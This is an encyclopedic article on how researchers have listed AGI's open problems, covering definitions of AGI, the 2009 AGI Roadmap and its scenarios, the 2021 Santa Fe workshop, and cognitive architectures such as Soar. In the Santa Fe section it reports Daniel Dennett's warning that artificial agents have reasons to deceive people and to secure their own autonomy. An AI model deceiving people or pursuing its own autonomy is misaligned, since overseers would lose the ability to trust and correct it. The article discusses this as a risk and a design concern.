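# Open Problems and Risks That Researchers List for Artificial General Intelligence

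## What counts as AGI, and what kinds of list researchers make

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task well and cannot carry the skill over to another. Human-level AI is an older term for nearly the same thing as AGI, though people who use it often have paid work in mind rather than mental ability. Since the 1950s, researchers who want to build such a system, and others who worry about what it would do, have listed what stands in the way and what could go wrong. These lists centre on open problems, which are capabilities or guarantees of safe behaviour that the list makers say no known method provides.

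How researchers define AGI determines what belongs on their list. If an AGI must be able to do most human jobs, the goals include physical skills, such as picking up a wet plate without dropping it. Researchers who define AGI by the range of its mental abilities can leave those skills out.

### One system under two definitions

The best-known definition of AGI in terms of paid work comes from Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research. In a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, he wrote that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes the sentence and takes it as its working goal. Read strictly, the sentence gives only a necessary condition, because special-purpose machines might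 also automate most paid tasks. Nilsson instead argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs.

Nilsson proposed the employment test to replace the Turing test, in which a machine passes if judges who converse with it take it for a human. The employment test measures what fraction of a list of occupations machines can perform acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints the passage with Nilsson's sample of 22 jobs, which range from paralegal and computer programmer to dishwasher and roofer's helper. To colleagues who might think the test too hard, Nilsson replied that humans do all of these jobs. He also counted jobs that machines could automate but have not yet automated, because many present jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did. This amendment appears in *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from MIRI, a research institute concerned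 with AI risk.

Other researchers define AGI by the range of things a mind can do. In their *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They propose three tiers of evidence, which Johnson summarises for the University of California. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few humans make. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading language models already meet the first two tiers, and that general intelligence does not require the third.

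GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, belongs to that class. It counts as generally intelligent by the tiers but fails Nilsson's test, though more narrowly than one might guess. Of his 22 sample jobs, eight consist mainly of manual work (housekeeping cleaner, roofer's helper, farm worker, dishwasher, home health aide, engine repairer, machine assembler, hand packer). Another four (library assistant, tour guide, security guard, retail salesperson) usually need someone there in person. A model without a body therefore can't do 12 of the 22, however well it does the other ten. The count is rough because it ignores how many people hold each job, and a capable robot under the model's control would change it.

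Definitions based on ability also differ from one another. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and deliberately excludes motor skills. It gives GPT-5 a score of 57 percent. It also concludes that GPT-5 is not an AGI, but the gaps it identifies, especially in storing new long-term memories, are unrelated to physical work such as dishwashing. A later model could therefore score 100 percent and still fail Nilsson's test. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind have also produced a taxonomy with ten faculties, so this way of defining the goal has some support beyond one paper.

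Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that more evidence about current systems would not settle whether they are AGI. He took the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic family, which includes Nilsson's test, was undecided for lack of evidence that the systems actually replace labour. These individual results are weak evidence, because one author chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, using sources from 2024 and 2025. His main point still holds, which is that the definitions measure different quantities, so measuring one more accurately does not provide a measurement of another.

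AI Impacts (2014), a project on the future of AI, points out another problem with the term "human-level". People's abilities are uneven, so a machine at least as good as a human at every skill would in practice be far better at many of them. The first machine to qualify would therefore look superhuman. Cost also matters, because a system that matches a worker but costs a thousand times the wage would not replace anyone.

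The lists are still useful because most of their items make sense without an agreed definition of AGI. Examples include a system forgetting what it learned last week or pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. Aguilera Briones exempts research on the behaviour and risks of AI systems from his complaint. The definition matters when an author claims that an item is necessary for AGI or that a list is complete.

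### Terms that the lists take for granted

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, which are called weights or parameters. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), a set of lecture slides for Stanford students, uses a small example from 1987, a network that turned the spelling of English words into sounds. Training changed the weights so that the sounds became more correct. Today's language models learn in the same general way but are vastly larger, and they output the next fragment of text instead of a sound.

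A symbolic system represents knowledge as explicit symbols and manipulates them by rules. In an example from *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022), a program represents "The apple is red" with one symbol for the apple, another for the colour, and a stored relation between them. If the program also has a rule that red apples are ripe, it can conclude that this apple is ripe, by steps that a person can read and check. But somebody has to supply the symbols and rules, and Rathi notes that such systems tend to be weak at learning. Neural networks learn well from data, but what they have learned is hard to read from their weights.

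A cognitive architecture is a fixed design of memories, processes and control meant to support every task an agent meets. Soar, a long-running symbolic project, is one example. A chess program also has a design, but not one meant to support cooking or conversation. Because a cognitive architecture is meant to support every task, Adams and colleagues require that a new task should need no reprogramming.

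Scaling means improving a model by adding computing power, data and parameters without changing the basic method. Much of the disagreement about what belongs on these lists is about how much scaling can achieve. For example, researchers who doubt that larger models will acquire a reliable memory list it as an open problem that needs a new method, while others are content to wait for larger models.

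A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Some writers, including Aguilera Briones, instead describe alignment as conformity to human values, which differs because a user can intend something harmful. A high score on a benchmark of ability is not evidence of alignment, because it measures what a system can do rather than which goals it pursues.

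### Five kinds of document

Researchers publish lists of problems in several kinds of documents, which differ in what they draw on and what they produce. Readers often treat them all as "what the experts say".

| Document | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop report | Discussion among an invited group | A record of what the group discussed and concluded |
| Roadmap | A starting point, a goal, and the authors' view of the ground between | Milestones, with or without a fixed order |
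| Literature review | Published work that the reviewers select | A summary and comparison of what others have proposed or found |
| Opinion survey | Answers to set questions from a sample of people | Counts, medians and the spread of opinion |
| Research agenda | A group's judgement of what it could usefully work on or pay for | Problems to work on |

A workshop report is good evidence of what its participants could agree to write down at the time. The choice of whom to invite determines much of the result, and readers can seldom tell whether a conclusion had everyone's support or came from two persistent speakers. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the participants' views shape the result, saying they expected each of the many current approaches to AGI to produce a slightly different list of requirements.

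A roadmap makes a bolder claim, that certain achievements lead to others. An ordinary technology roadmap follows a single line from a known start to an agreed result, but Adams and colleagues say they began with neither for AGI. A roadmap can therefore show how researchers think the problems depend on each other, but not that a successful system will follow that route. For example, language models now do olympiad mathematics, which comes late in any human curriculum, without having first learned to reach for things as infants do.

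A literature review has the advantage that readers can trace each claim to a publication. In a systematic review, the authors also follow a protocol they registered beforehand and try to cover everything relevant. Many AGI reviewers do neither, so their conclusions depend on what they chose to include. Rathi's paper is a minor example, and not a very authoritative one. At the end of 2021, he weighed three routes to AGI: emulation of the human brain; AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfect decision-maker that no computer can run; and integrated cognitive architectures, which he judged the most promising. His summary of the candidates omits scaling, the route on which the leading laboratories were about to spend most of their money.

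An opinion survey can quantify disagreement, which a consensus text tends to hide. But it measures belief, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Aguilera Briones cites an expert survey that asked about two outcomes that sound nearly equivalent. The median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, but full automation of labour did not reach a 50% chance until 2116, 69 years later.

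A research agenda is strong evidence of what a group considers both important and workable, because the group commits its own time or money to it. It is poor evidence about the problems it omits, which the group may consider trivial or hopeless, or may lack the training to work on. Agendas that ask for funds also tend to be optimistic.

All five share a limit. Saying that no known method solves a problem is a claim about every existing method, but researchers can vouch only for the methods they know, and one counterexample refutes the claim. Agreement among many researchers is weaker evidence than it seems if they all read the same journals.

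### From the Dartmouth proposal to the panels of 2025 and 2026

The field's first list is also the document that launched it. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for two months and ten men in the summer of 1956. They started from a conjecture: people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They then named seven aspects of the problem:

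1. **Automatic computers.** The main obstacle, they thought, was the inability to write programs that made full use of existing machines, rather than the machines' speed or memory.
2. **Language.** They speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, and asked how to program a computer to use a language.
3. **Neuron nets.** How should one arrange a set of hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts?
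4. **The size of a calculation.** Trying every possible answer in order is inefficient, so the field needed a theory of how complex a calculation is.
5. **Self-improvement.** A truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and some schemes for this deserved study.
6. **Abstractions.** They wanted a classification of the kinds of abstraction, and methods by which a machine could form them from sensory and other data.
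7. **Randomness and creativity.** Creative thinking might differ from merely competent thinking by an injection of randomness under the guidance of intuition.

In the terms above, this is a research agenda, and an optimistic one. The four proposers thought a selected group could make a significant advance on one or more of the problems in a single summer. Under the fourth heading, they called a problem well-defined if a mechanical test can check whether a proposed answer is valid. They gave no such test for language, abstraction or creativity, and later authors have argued about whether machines have those abilities. The first item has held up least well, because although better programs did matter, today's language models also depend on far more computing power than anyone had in 1955.

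Over the following decades most of the field turned to narrower work. Nilsson contrasted "strong AI", the human-level goal that some researchers kept, with "weak AI", which seeks to "build machines that help humans" (quoted in Brynjolfsson 2022). Narrow successes, such as those in chess, disappointed people who had hoped for more. MIRI recalls that Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect. IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Adams and colleagues observe that it could not apply the skill to anything else without substantial reprogramming by humans. In his 2008 slides Nilsson listed 22 technical tools that AI had produced, remarked that little work was going on towards human-level AI, and asked why. He included neural networks and backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting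 their weights, but gave no sign that they would matter more than the rest. He said we would have to wait and see which approach would succeed.

By then a minority of researchers had begun to organise around the original goal. John Laird and Pat Langley held two workshops on how to evaluate human-level AI, in Ann Arbor in late 2008 and in Tempe in early 2009. A roadmap workshop followed in Knoxville in October 2009. The 12 requirements that Adams and colleagues adopted afterwards concern knowledge, deliberation and learning. Like the seven Dartmouth topics, they do not include safety.

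From about 2015, researchers who worried about the consequences of building AGI published their own agendas on how to specify goals for capable systems, supervise those systems and keep them open to correction. Self-improvement, a research aim in the Dartmouth proposal, now also appeared as a risk.

The panels and surveys of 2025 and 2026 were larger and combined different kinds of document. *Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025) describes how 24 researchers wrote 17 chapters for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, including one on AGI, and drew on survey answers from 475 colleagues. Less than a year later, Chen and colleagues declared in *Nature* that human-level intelligence had arrived, so anyone who now lists what AGI still lacks has some readers who think it already exists.

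## How a workshop builds a list: the 2009 AGI Roadmap

Most lists of open problems give little sign of who argued for what. The AGI Roadmap is easier to trace because several of the people involved also wrote about the steps that led to it. Adams and colleagues, twelve researchers from universities, IBM and small AI organisations, published it in 2012. They wanted a common framework in which groups with rival designs could compare results, and they considered the lack of one the greatest non-technical obstacle to AGI.

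### From Ann Arbor to Knoxville

The first meeting took place in Ann Arbor in October 2008, with funds from the US Navy's research office. According to *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, by Laird, Wray and colleagues, thirteen participants discussed how to tell whether a system was getting closer to human-level intelligence. They judged that the Turing test had failed as a scientific tool, partly because it offers no easier challenges to guide research along the way. They also thought the results of any replacement would be hard to interpret, because a system's behaviour depends on its fixed design, the knowledge its programmers put in, and what it has learned since. One system might beat another simply because it started with better knowledge. The participants did not try to produce a roadmap and chose not to propose tests. John Laird and Pat Langley held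 a second workshop in Tempe a few months later.

The roadmap took shape around AGI-09, a conference in March 2009. The *Conference Schedule* lists Itamar Arel, an electrical engineer at the University of Tennessee, for ten minutes on the opening evening under "AGI Roadmap Project". Arel also spoke on the subject at *The Future of AI*, the workshop after the conference, and his talk set off a discussion. He and Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI company Novamente, then organised the Knoxville meeting for October.

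Goertzel (2009) laid out the plan in *funding sought for Human-Level AI Roadmapping workshop at U. Tennessee Knoxville*, a letter asking Jeffrey Epstein for money. The letter comes from an unofficial copy of files that the US Justice Department released, so its details need some caution. It does not show whether Epstein paid. Goertzel planned a weekend for 10 to 12 people, who would present no papers, settle preliminary questions by telephone beforehand, and write one article together afterwards. He wrote that the National Science Foundation would pay only if the organisers invited its people and scheduled talks, which he did not want.

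He listed thirteen people as confirmed. Eight of them co-wrote the roadmap with four people who were not on the June list. The other five were the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the AI researchers Stan Franklin and Barbara Hayes-Roth, and two staff members of military research offices. It is unclear from the article whether these five stayed away or attended and declined to sign. Laird and Langley did not sign either, although the list of requirements came from Laird's work.

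The letter also casts doubt on one part of the published account. Adams and colleagues write that they "finally settled on a developmental approach", which follows human development from birth to adulthood. Yet in June, four months before the meeting, Goertzel had already described milestones drawn from child development as the project's basis, and cited a white paper he had written with Arel and Matthias Scheutz. If the copy is accurate, the organisers had chosen the approach before the meeting, and the participants worked out its details.

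J. Storrs Hall, another co-author, wrote in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, just after the meeting ended, that the main problem was that nobody really knew how intelligence works, which pieces are essential, or whether it rests on a few principles or many unrelated techniques. So the group began by looking for tasks that a general intelligence could do but no hand-coded narrow program could. Hall proposed making coffee in a stranger's house, and most of his text reappears almost word for word in the 2012 article. He had called the task a *pons asinorum*, an early hurdle that stops the unprepared, but in the article it became the equivalent of a Turing test for robots.

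### Eight characteristics and twelve requirements

The requirements come from Laird and Wray's *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (2010). Laird and Wray first described the environments, tasks and agents that matter for human-level intelligence, then asked what a cognitive architecture must do to cope with them.

Adams and colleagues adopted the eight characteristics with small changes. The environment is complex, with diverse and richly structured objects (C1). It is dynamic and open (C2), so an agent cannot rely on a fixed list of things it might encounter. Regularities that matter to a task exist at several time scales (C3). In a kitchen, for example, milk can boil over in seconds but takes days to run out. Other agents affect performance (C4), and tasks can be complex, diverse and novel (C5). Interactions between agent, environment and tasks are complex but limited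 (C6), the agent has limited computing resources (C7), and its existence is long-term and continual (C8).

An agent that exists for years in an open environment will meet things its programmers never thought of, so it has to learn as it goes, which is the last of the twelve requirements, R11. The roadmap changed the first requirement, R0. Laird and Wray had asked for a fixed structure for all tasks. Adams and colleagues wanted to allow a system that grows, perhaps changing its own structure dramatically, so they asked only that no programmer should have to intervene for a new task.

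The two groups also disagreed about whether the requirements are necessary for human-level intelligence. Laird and Wray thought they were, though probably not sufficient. Adams and colleagues thought they were most likely neither necessary nor sufficient, which makes the roadmap's list hard to refute. A system that reached human level without meeting R8 would contradict Laird and Wray but not the roadmap.

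Another problem was that participants submitted their scenarios before the October 2009 workshop, but the requirements appeared in print only in 2010. The authors had to match scenarios to requirements afterwards, and did so explicitly for a few. A child's reading course, for instance, is not itself a dynamic environment (C2), although its stories describe one, and other agents matter (C4) only if the course includes group exercises.

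### A landscape without a route

The 2009 AGI Roadmap had no agreed starting point because each approach to AGI assumed a different initial state. A researcher who builds logical reasoners starts from a program with language and rules but no vision, while a roboticist starts from a robot that can see and grasp but not speak. The roadmap therefore drew a landscape first and placed milestones on it, so that each group could take its own route.

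The landscape is a grid whose vertical axis has the psychologist Jean Piaget's four stages of development. Infants up to two learn to perceive and move. Children from two to six form mental images and words but cannot yet combine them consistently. From six to adolescence they master basic logic and number, and after that they can reason about hypothetical events. The horizontal axis has three ideas from Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised the role of other people in a child's development. In internalisation, speaking aloud becomes silent thought. The zone of proximal development covers what a child can do with help but not alone. Tools of intellectual adaptation are the books, calculators and traditions that a culture hands down.

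This second axis is weaker than the first. Piaget's stages come in order, but the processes Vygotsky describes can all occur at the same age. For example, a six-year-old and a doctoral student both have a zone of proximal development. A milestone further to the right on the grid is therefore not clearly later or harder.

The authors also listed 14 areas of human competence, each with examples:

- perception, actuation (moving and using tools) and attention
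- memory, learning and reasoning
- planning and motivation
- communication and social interaction
- emotion, and the modelling of oneself and others
- building or creation, and quantitative skill

The 2009 AGI Roadmap calls its list intuitive, and the list is rough in places. For example, sympathy and empathy appear under both emotion and the modelling of oneself and others. The list was meant to stop researchers from choosing only the tasks that suit their test environment.

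They refused to put these areas in order. Developmental roboticists and deep-learning researchers (who train neural networks with many layers) tended to begin with perception and movement, and logicians with language and inference. Any sequence would have implied that one camp was working on the wrong thing. A survey by Baum and colleagues, which AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises, also found little agreement among 21 attendees of the 2009 conference about which of several milestones would come first. The milestones included passing a Turing test, matching a third-grade pupil and doing Nobel-quality science. The attendees agreed only that superhuman AI would not come before the others.

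Neutrality kept the twelve authors together, but it left the roadmap without most of what a roadmap should provide. Funders cannot use it to decide what to pay for first. It does not claim that one competence depends on another, so no experiment can show the order to be wrong. To stay neutral, the authors also preferred not to turn it into a competition, which would have required deciding which tasks come first.

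Goertzel later took the opposite approach. *From here to AGI* (Goertzel and Yu, 2014) proposed developing a single architecture through six applications at once, from video games and mobile robots to genomics and theorem proving. It projected that this could take a decade or less, a prediction that readers could check. By 2024, when the decade ended, chatbots and programs that write code were in wide use, but they ran on large neural networks that other groups had built.

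### The scenarios

A scenario combines tasks, an environment and assumptions about how the system interacts with that environment. Adams and colleagues say they present seven scenarios, but only six have their own headings. The seventh could be Nilsson's employment test, which has a seventh mark in the final diagram, or the count could treat the robot and virtual versions of preschool as separate scenarios.

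In **general video-game learning**, a system must learn many games, including some its developers have never seen. It gets only the picture, the sound and a controller, plus the game's score as a signal of pleasure or pain. It has to learn the rules by playing.

The preschool learning scenario puts a robot or a simulated child among blocks, balls and people to talk to. One proposed task is a classic test from child psychology. Ben puts a ball in a red box while Sam watches. Sam leaves, Ben moves the ball to a blue box, and Sam comes back. The system must say where Sam thinks the ball is.

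For **reading comprehension**, the system works through the primary-school reading course and takes the same tests as the pupils. It starts with picture books, where the drawings tell much of the story. By the end it must read critically, judging the author's purpose and looking for misinformation.

**Story or scene comprehension** requires a system to watch a cartoon and retell it in words, or to read a story and turn it into a film sequence. Researchers could give children the same material and compare their performance with the system's.

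In the **school learning** scenario, the AI system appears as an avatar on a screen in a real high-school classroom. Software, or hidden staff if necessary, turns speech and gestures into symbols so the system can skip the hard problems of sight and hearing. Examiners would assess its academic progress, how it solves problems, how the students get on with it, and whether they learn more or less with it in the room.

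The **Wozniak test** is Hall's coffee task, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever do it. A robot must knock at an unfamiliar house, explain why it has come, find the kitchen, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions but receives no physical help. The authors argue that cheating would be very hard, because kitchens vary too much for anyone to program each movement in advance.

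The workshop participants knew that developers could cheat on a long list of tasks by writing a narrow program for each one and adding a switch that picks the right program. To prevent this, they chose broad families of tasks and unannounced environments, such as any preschool rather than a known one. This should work as long as the examiners keep finding new variants.

### Video games checked against the requirements

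Laird and Wray had challenged the field to find tasks that exercise every requirement at once. General video-game learning looks like a good candidate because games vary so much. The table shows whether the scenario, as Adams and colleagues describe it, exercises each requirement.

| Requirement | Does the video-game scenario test it? |
|---|---|
| R0. New tasks need no reprogramming | Yes. The developers do not know the games beforehand. |
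| R1. Realise a symbol system | No. A score does not show how the system represents the game. |
| R2. Use knowledge tied to one sense | Yes, for sight and sometimes hearing. |
| R3. Use large bodies of diverse knowledge | Hardly in *Pong*, more in a long adventure game. |
| R4. Use knowledge at different levels of generality | In part, if skills from one genre help in another. |
| R5. Use "diverse levels of knowledge" | Unclear. The authors do not explain the phrase. |
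| R6. Hold beliefs independent of current perception | Yes where objects leave the screen, barely in *Pong*. |
| R7. Use rich, hierarchical control knowledge | Only in games with goals inside goals. |
| R8. Use knowledge about its own thinking | Not directly. |
| R9. Deliberate with and without time limits | Most games impose limits, and only some wait for the player. |
| R10. Learn in diverse ways | In part. The system learns by trial and observation, but nobody teaches it. |
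| R11. Learn incrementally while acting | Yes, since learning time counts towards the result. |

Three of the twelve requirements (R0, R2 and R11) are tested whichever games the organisers choose. Six are tested only partially, or only if the organisers choose suitable games. A high score would reveal little about the remaining three (R1, R5 and R8). R1 and R8 concern a system's internal workings, so a test of behaviour can't settle them unless researchers also examine the design. The test of R11 is also incomplete, because the rules don't require the system to return to the first game and show that it can still play it.

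### What became of the scenarios

Video games had the most success later. In 2013 a group at the University of Alberta released the Arcade Learning Environment, free software that let any program play old Atari games through the same interface. No one in the group had co-written the roadmap. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, used the software for its deep Q-network, or DQN, and published the main results in *Nature* in 2015.

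DQN is a neural network that takes recent screen images as input and estimates, for each possible move, the total score the player can still expect. This estimate is written Q(s, a) for a screen s and a move a. The program usually makes the move with the highest estimate. If the move earns r points and leads to screen s′, training pushes Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over the next possible moves a′ and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later points. This spreads credit for a point back to the earlier moves that made it possible. Working out which earlier moves deserve credit is the credit assignment problem, which Adams and colleagues said nobody had yet solved in a way that scales.

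With one design and one set of settings, DQN reached at least 75 percent of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. But the researchers trained a new network for each game, on the equivalent of about 38 days of play. DQN therefore met R0 in the sense that nobody rewrote the program for each game, although a network trained on one game had learned nothing about the next. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual set, again with separate training for each.

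None of this fully met the scenario, because the developers knew the games. The General Video Game AI Competition, which began in 2014, hid its test games, but its main track gave entrants a simulator for trying out moves in advance, which the roadmap had ruled out. ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark of unfamiliar small games without instructions, comes closer to the scenario. The best scores on it rose steeply within months.

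The language model GPT-4 learned reading comprehension from a vast amount of text, rather than by working up from picture books as the authors expected. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it scored at about the 93rd percentile on the reading and writing part of the SAT, a US college entrance test. Language models now do well in examinations, but the high-school scenario, with its avatar in a classroom, seems never to have become a shared test. Researchers therefore have little evidence about how a system learns alongside other pupils over a term.

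For scene comprehension, products can now translate between video and text in both directions. Language models that accept video can describe a clip, and video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, first shown in 2024, can produce a clip from a written scene. Comparing them with children on the same material would have provided a measurement, but this has not become standard.

In 2018 Rolfe and Haugh, who made their assessment for DARPA, the US defence research agency, wrote in *Framework for Assessing AI Systems' Cognitive Architectures* that research had still not produced a computer system with a five-year-old's intelligence. Researchers soon tested language models on the parts of preschool that can be written down. In a 2024 study by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, GPT-4 solved 75 percent of tasks like the one with Sam and the ball, about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman, another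 psychologist, had found that small changes to such tasks, such as making a container transparent, misled an earlier model. Neither study tested the robot version of preschool, in which a teacher bends the robot's body into a pose that it has to repeat later.

Robots have done parts of the coffee task. In 2024 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot putting a pod into a coffee machine already in front of it and starting the machine. A year later another company, Physical Intelligence, had robots tidy kitchens in homes absent from their training data, which is closer to what Hall wanted. It is hard to say whether any robot has passed the full test, because nobody runs it. The test has no examiner, no sample of houses, and no required success rate.

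### How much progress is 50 percent?

The 2009 AGI Roadmap offers a way to measure progress. If a system performs well in several scenarios on tasks that cover 25 percent of the competency areas, its makers may claim interesting progress. Covering 50 percent would count as very substantial progress, and 90 percent as almost reaching AGI.

One can fairly easily credit a current language model that also accepts images, at least in part, with six of the roadmap's 14 areas: reasoning, communication, planning, social interaction, quantitative skill and creation. It fails at actuation because it has no body. The other seven depend on questions that the roadmap leaves open, such as whether recognising a person's distress counts as emotion or whether a long text window counts as memory. The model covers 6 areas (43 percent) if every answer is no and 13 (93 percent) if every answer is yes. Depending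 on the answers, the same system could therefore fall short of very substantial progress or be almost there.

Fixing this would have meant defining tasks and thresholds, and the authors knew it. They listed the next steps as describing the scenarios in more detail, refining the competencies, and writing tasks with metrics. They invited other researchers to join, but named nobody to do the work and set no date or budget. They left individual projects a harder question, whether an architecture that meets some of the requirements can be extended to meet the rest. In an earlier attempt to continue the work, AGI-10, the next conference in the series, had announced a workshop called "Roadmap and Future of AI". Work on video games advanced without the roadmap's help once an outside group built software that others could use.

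The choice of authors probably also affected the contents. Goertzel told his correspondent that he and Arel each had a thorough AGI design of their own, which gave them good reason to prefer a list that favoured no particular design. The absence of safety from the requirements is harder to explain, because Hall, another author, had written a book on machine ethics. Altruism and self-control appear only as human competencies to reproduce, and the article mentions the study of social implications as related work that others could do.

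### A different procedure: Santa Fe, 2021

The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems in New Mexico, held its workshop in March 2021 with the kind of arrangement Goertzel had tried to avoid. The National Science Foundation paid for it, and 15 speakers gave talks. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises each talk under the speaker's name, then draws out themes, including disputes as well as agreements.

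The speakers broadly agreed that intelligence takes several forms, that social groups are important to it, and that general intelligence involves some higher-order ability to choose among strategies. They disagreed about whether slow, effortful thinking differs in kind from fast, automatic thinking. The neuroscientist John Krakauer said that nobody knows what higher-level thinking is, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik did not find the distinction very useful for studying children. A jointly signed list would probably have reduced this dispute to one neutral item. The roadmap's "spectrum of bounded and unbounded deliberation" may be the result of a similar reduction.

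Keeping the names also preserved a warning from Dennett, whom Goertzel had listed for Knoxville twelve years earlier, about the risks of artificial agents. Dennett argued that any such agent has reasons to deceive people and to secure its own autonomy, whatever its goals. He therefore advised researchers to build AI systems that propose solutions for humans to choose among, not machines that direct themselves. This advice appears in the summary of his talk but not in the themes at the end of the report.

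The procedure has its own biases. Two of the speakers, Melanie Mitchell and Melanie Moses, also led the project and co-wrote the report, so they helped decide what counted as a theme. At least six of the 15 speakers held positions at the institute. Follow-up was better organised than in Knoxville because the grant was for planning a new AI institute and the team intended to hold four more workshops on set subjects.

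The Santa Fe team wanted a taxonomy of intelligence rather than milestones, and it produced almost no tests that a system could pass or fail. Mitchell came closest when she remarked that young children beat computers at common-sense reasoning. Language models have since overtaken children on many written tests of common sense, though a machine that can answer questions about a spilled drink may still be unable to wipe it up. Her general claim, that progress on narrow tasks need not be progress towards general intelligence, is much harder to check because she gave no task or score that would count against it.

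## Unsolved problems in cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design to which its builders add only knowledge for each new task. Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, has controlled mobile robots, flown simulated military aircraft and learned to play solitaire. Psychologists use the other long-running design, ACT-R, mostly to model human behaviour. Researchers have published several lists of what their designs still can't do.

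### One decision in Soar

Soar's manual uses a toy task. Blocks A, B and C stand on a table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Working memory holds the current situation as small facts, each with an object, an attribute and a value, such as "block B / is on / the table". Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, divides each decision cycle into five phases:

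1. **Input.** Data from the senses enter working memory. The toy program has no senses, so it starts with a description of the three blocks.
2. **Elaboration.** Every if-then rule whose conditions match the situation fires, all in parallel. One rule concludes that a block with nothing on it is clear. Others propose operators, which are candidate actions. Each of the three clear blocks could go onto either of the other two, so the rules propose six moves. Further rules can state preferences among them.
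3. **Selection.** A fixed procedure reads the preferences and picks one operator. The manual's program has no favourite among the six, so Soar picks at random. Only B onto C leads straight to the goal.
4. **Application.** Suppose Soar picks that move. Rules replace the fact that B is on the table with the fact that B is on C. The conclusion that C is clear disappears automatically because its conditions no longer hold.
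5. **Output.** Commands go to the motors, if there are any.

Soar also saves a snapshot of the situation to long-term memory at the end of each decision. On the next cycle, only three moves are possible, and moving A onto B completes the tower.

If the rules gave Soar no basis for choosing and did not allow a random choice, it would reach an impasse. It would then open a substate, a separate workspace where it can simulate each move if it has rules that predict the results. Once it finds that moving B onto C leaves only one more move, it creates a preference for that move, which ends the impasse. A learning mechanism called chunking then traces which facts the conclusion depended on and writes a new rule with those facts as its conditions. The next time the situation comes up, the rule fires immediately and Soar doesn't need to search.

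Laird (2022) explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that ACT-R's working memory consists of a fixed set of small buffers. ACT-R fires one rule at a time, chosen by how well its conditions match and how useful it has been. An ACT-R agent therefore has to keep many intermediate results in long-term memory and fetch them as needed. This design helps psychologists model the limits of human short-term memory, while Soar's unlimited working memory makes it easier to build complex agents.

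### Three families of design

In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimate that there are around 300 cognitive architectures. They found 195 through surveys, online catalogues and a literature search, and kept 84 for study. To qualify, a design generally needed a working implementation, several peer-reviewed papers and at least one practical application. They counted 49 of the 84 as active, which required only one paper or website update in the past year. They collected more than 900 practical projects that used the architectures. Only a few designs, including Soar, ACT-R and LIDA, explicitly aimed at AGI. Others modelled one ability, such as attention, or did one job, such as inspecting surfaces.

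The survey sorts the designs into three families. Symbolic architectures plan and reason well but cope badly with perception and changing surroundings. In a kitchen, a symbolic system could work out that it must fetch a cup before pouring, but somebody would have to tell it which object is the cup. Emergent architectures, most of which use neural networks, learn patterns from sensory data, so they recognise things well but do poorly at abstract reasoning. An emergent system could learn to spot cups in camera images but struggle with a plan of twenty steps. Hybrid architectures combine the two approaches and account for most of the architectures begun since 2000.

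These families overlap. Kotseruba and Tsotsos cite Soar as an example of symbolic rules, but newer versions include non-symbolic parts, and Serov's *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026) lists it as a hybrid. Serov also argues that designers in both traditions decide in advance what the system can perceive, either by writing its list of symbols or by choosing its training pictures. He is a lone author promoting his own design, but the problem is old, and a hybrid still has it at the point where the network's output is converted into a symbol.

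### What the field's own reviews list

In *Cognitive architectures* (2009), Langley, Laird and Rogers reviewed the capabilities an architecture should support and the work that remained. Most researchers had focused on solving problems and carrying out actions, and had paid less attention to categorisation, understanding and memory of past events. Few architectures managed an agent's limited attention, let the agent explain its decisions, or gave emotions a purpose.

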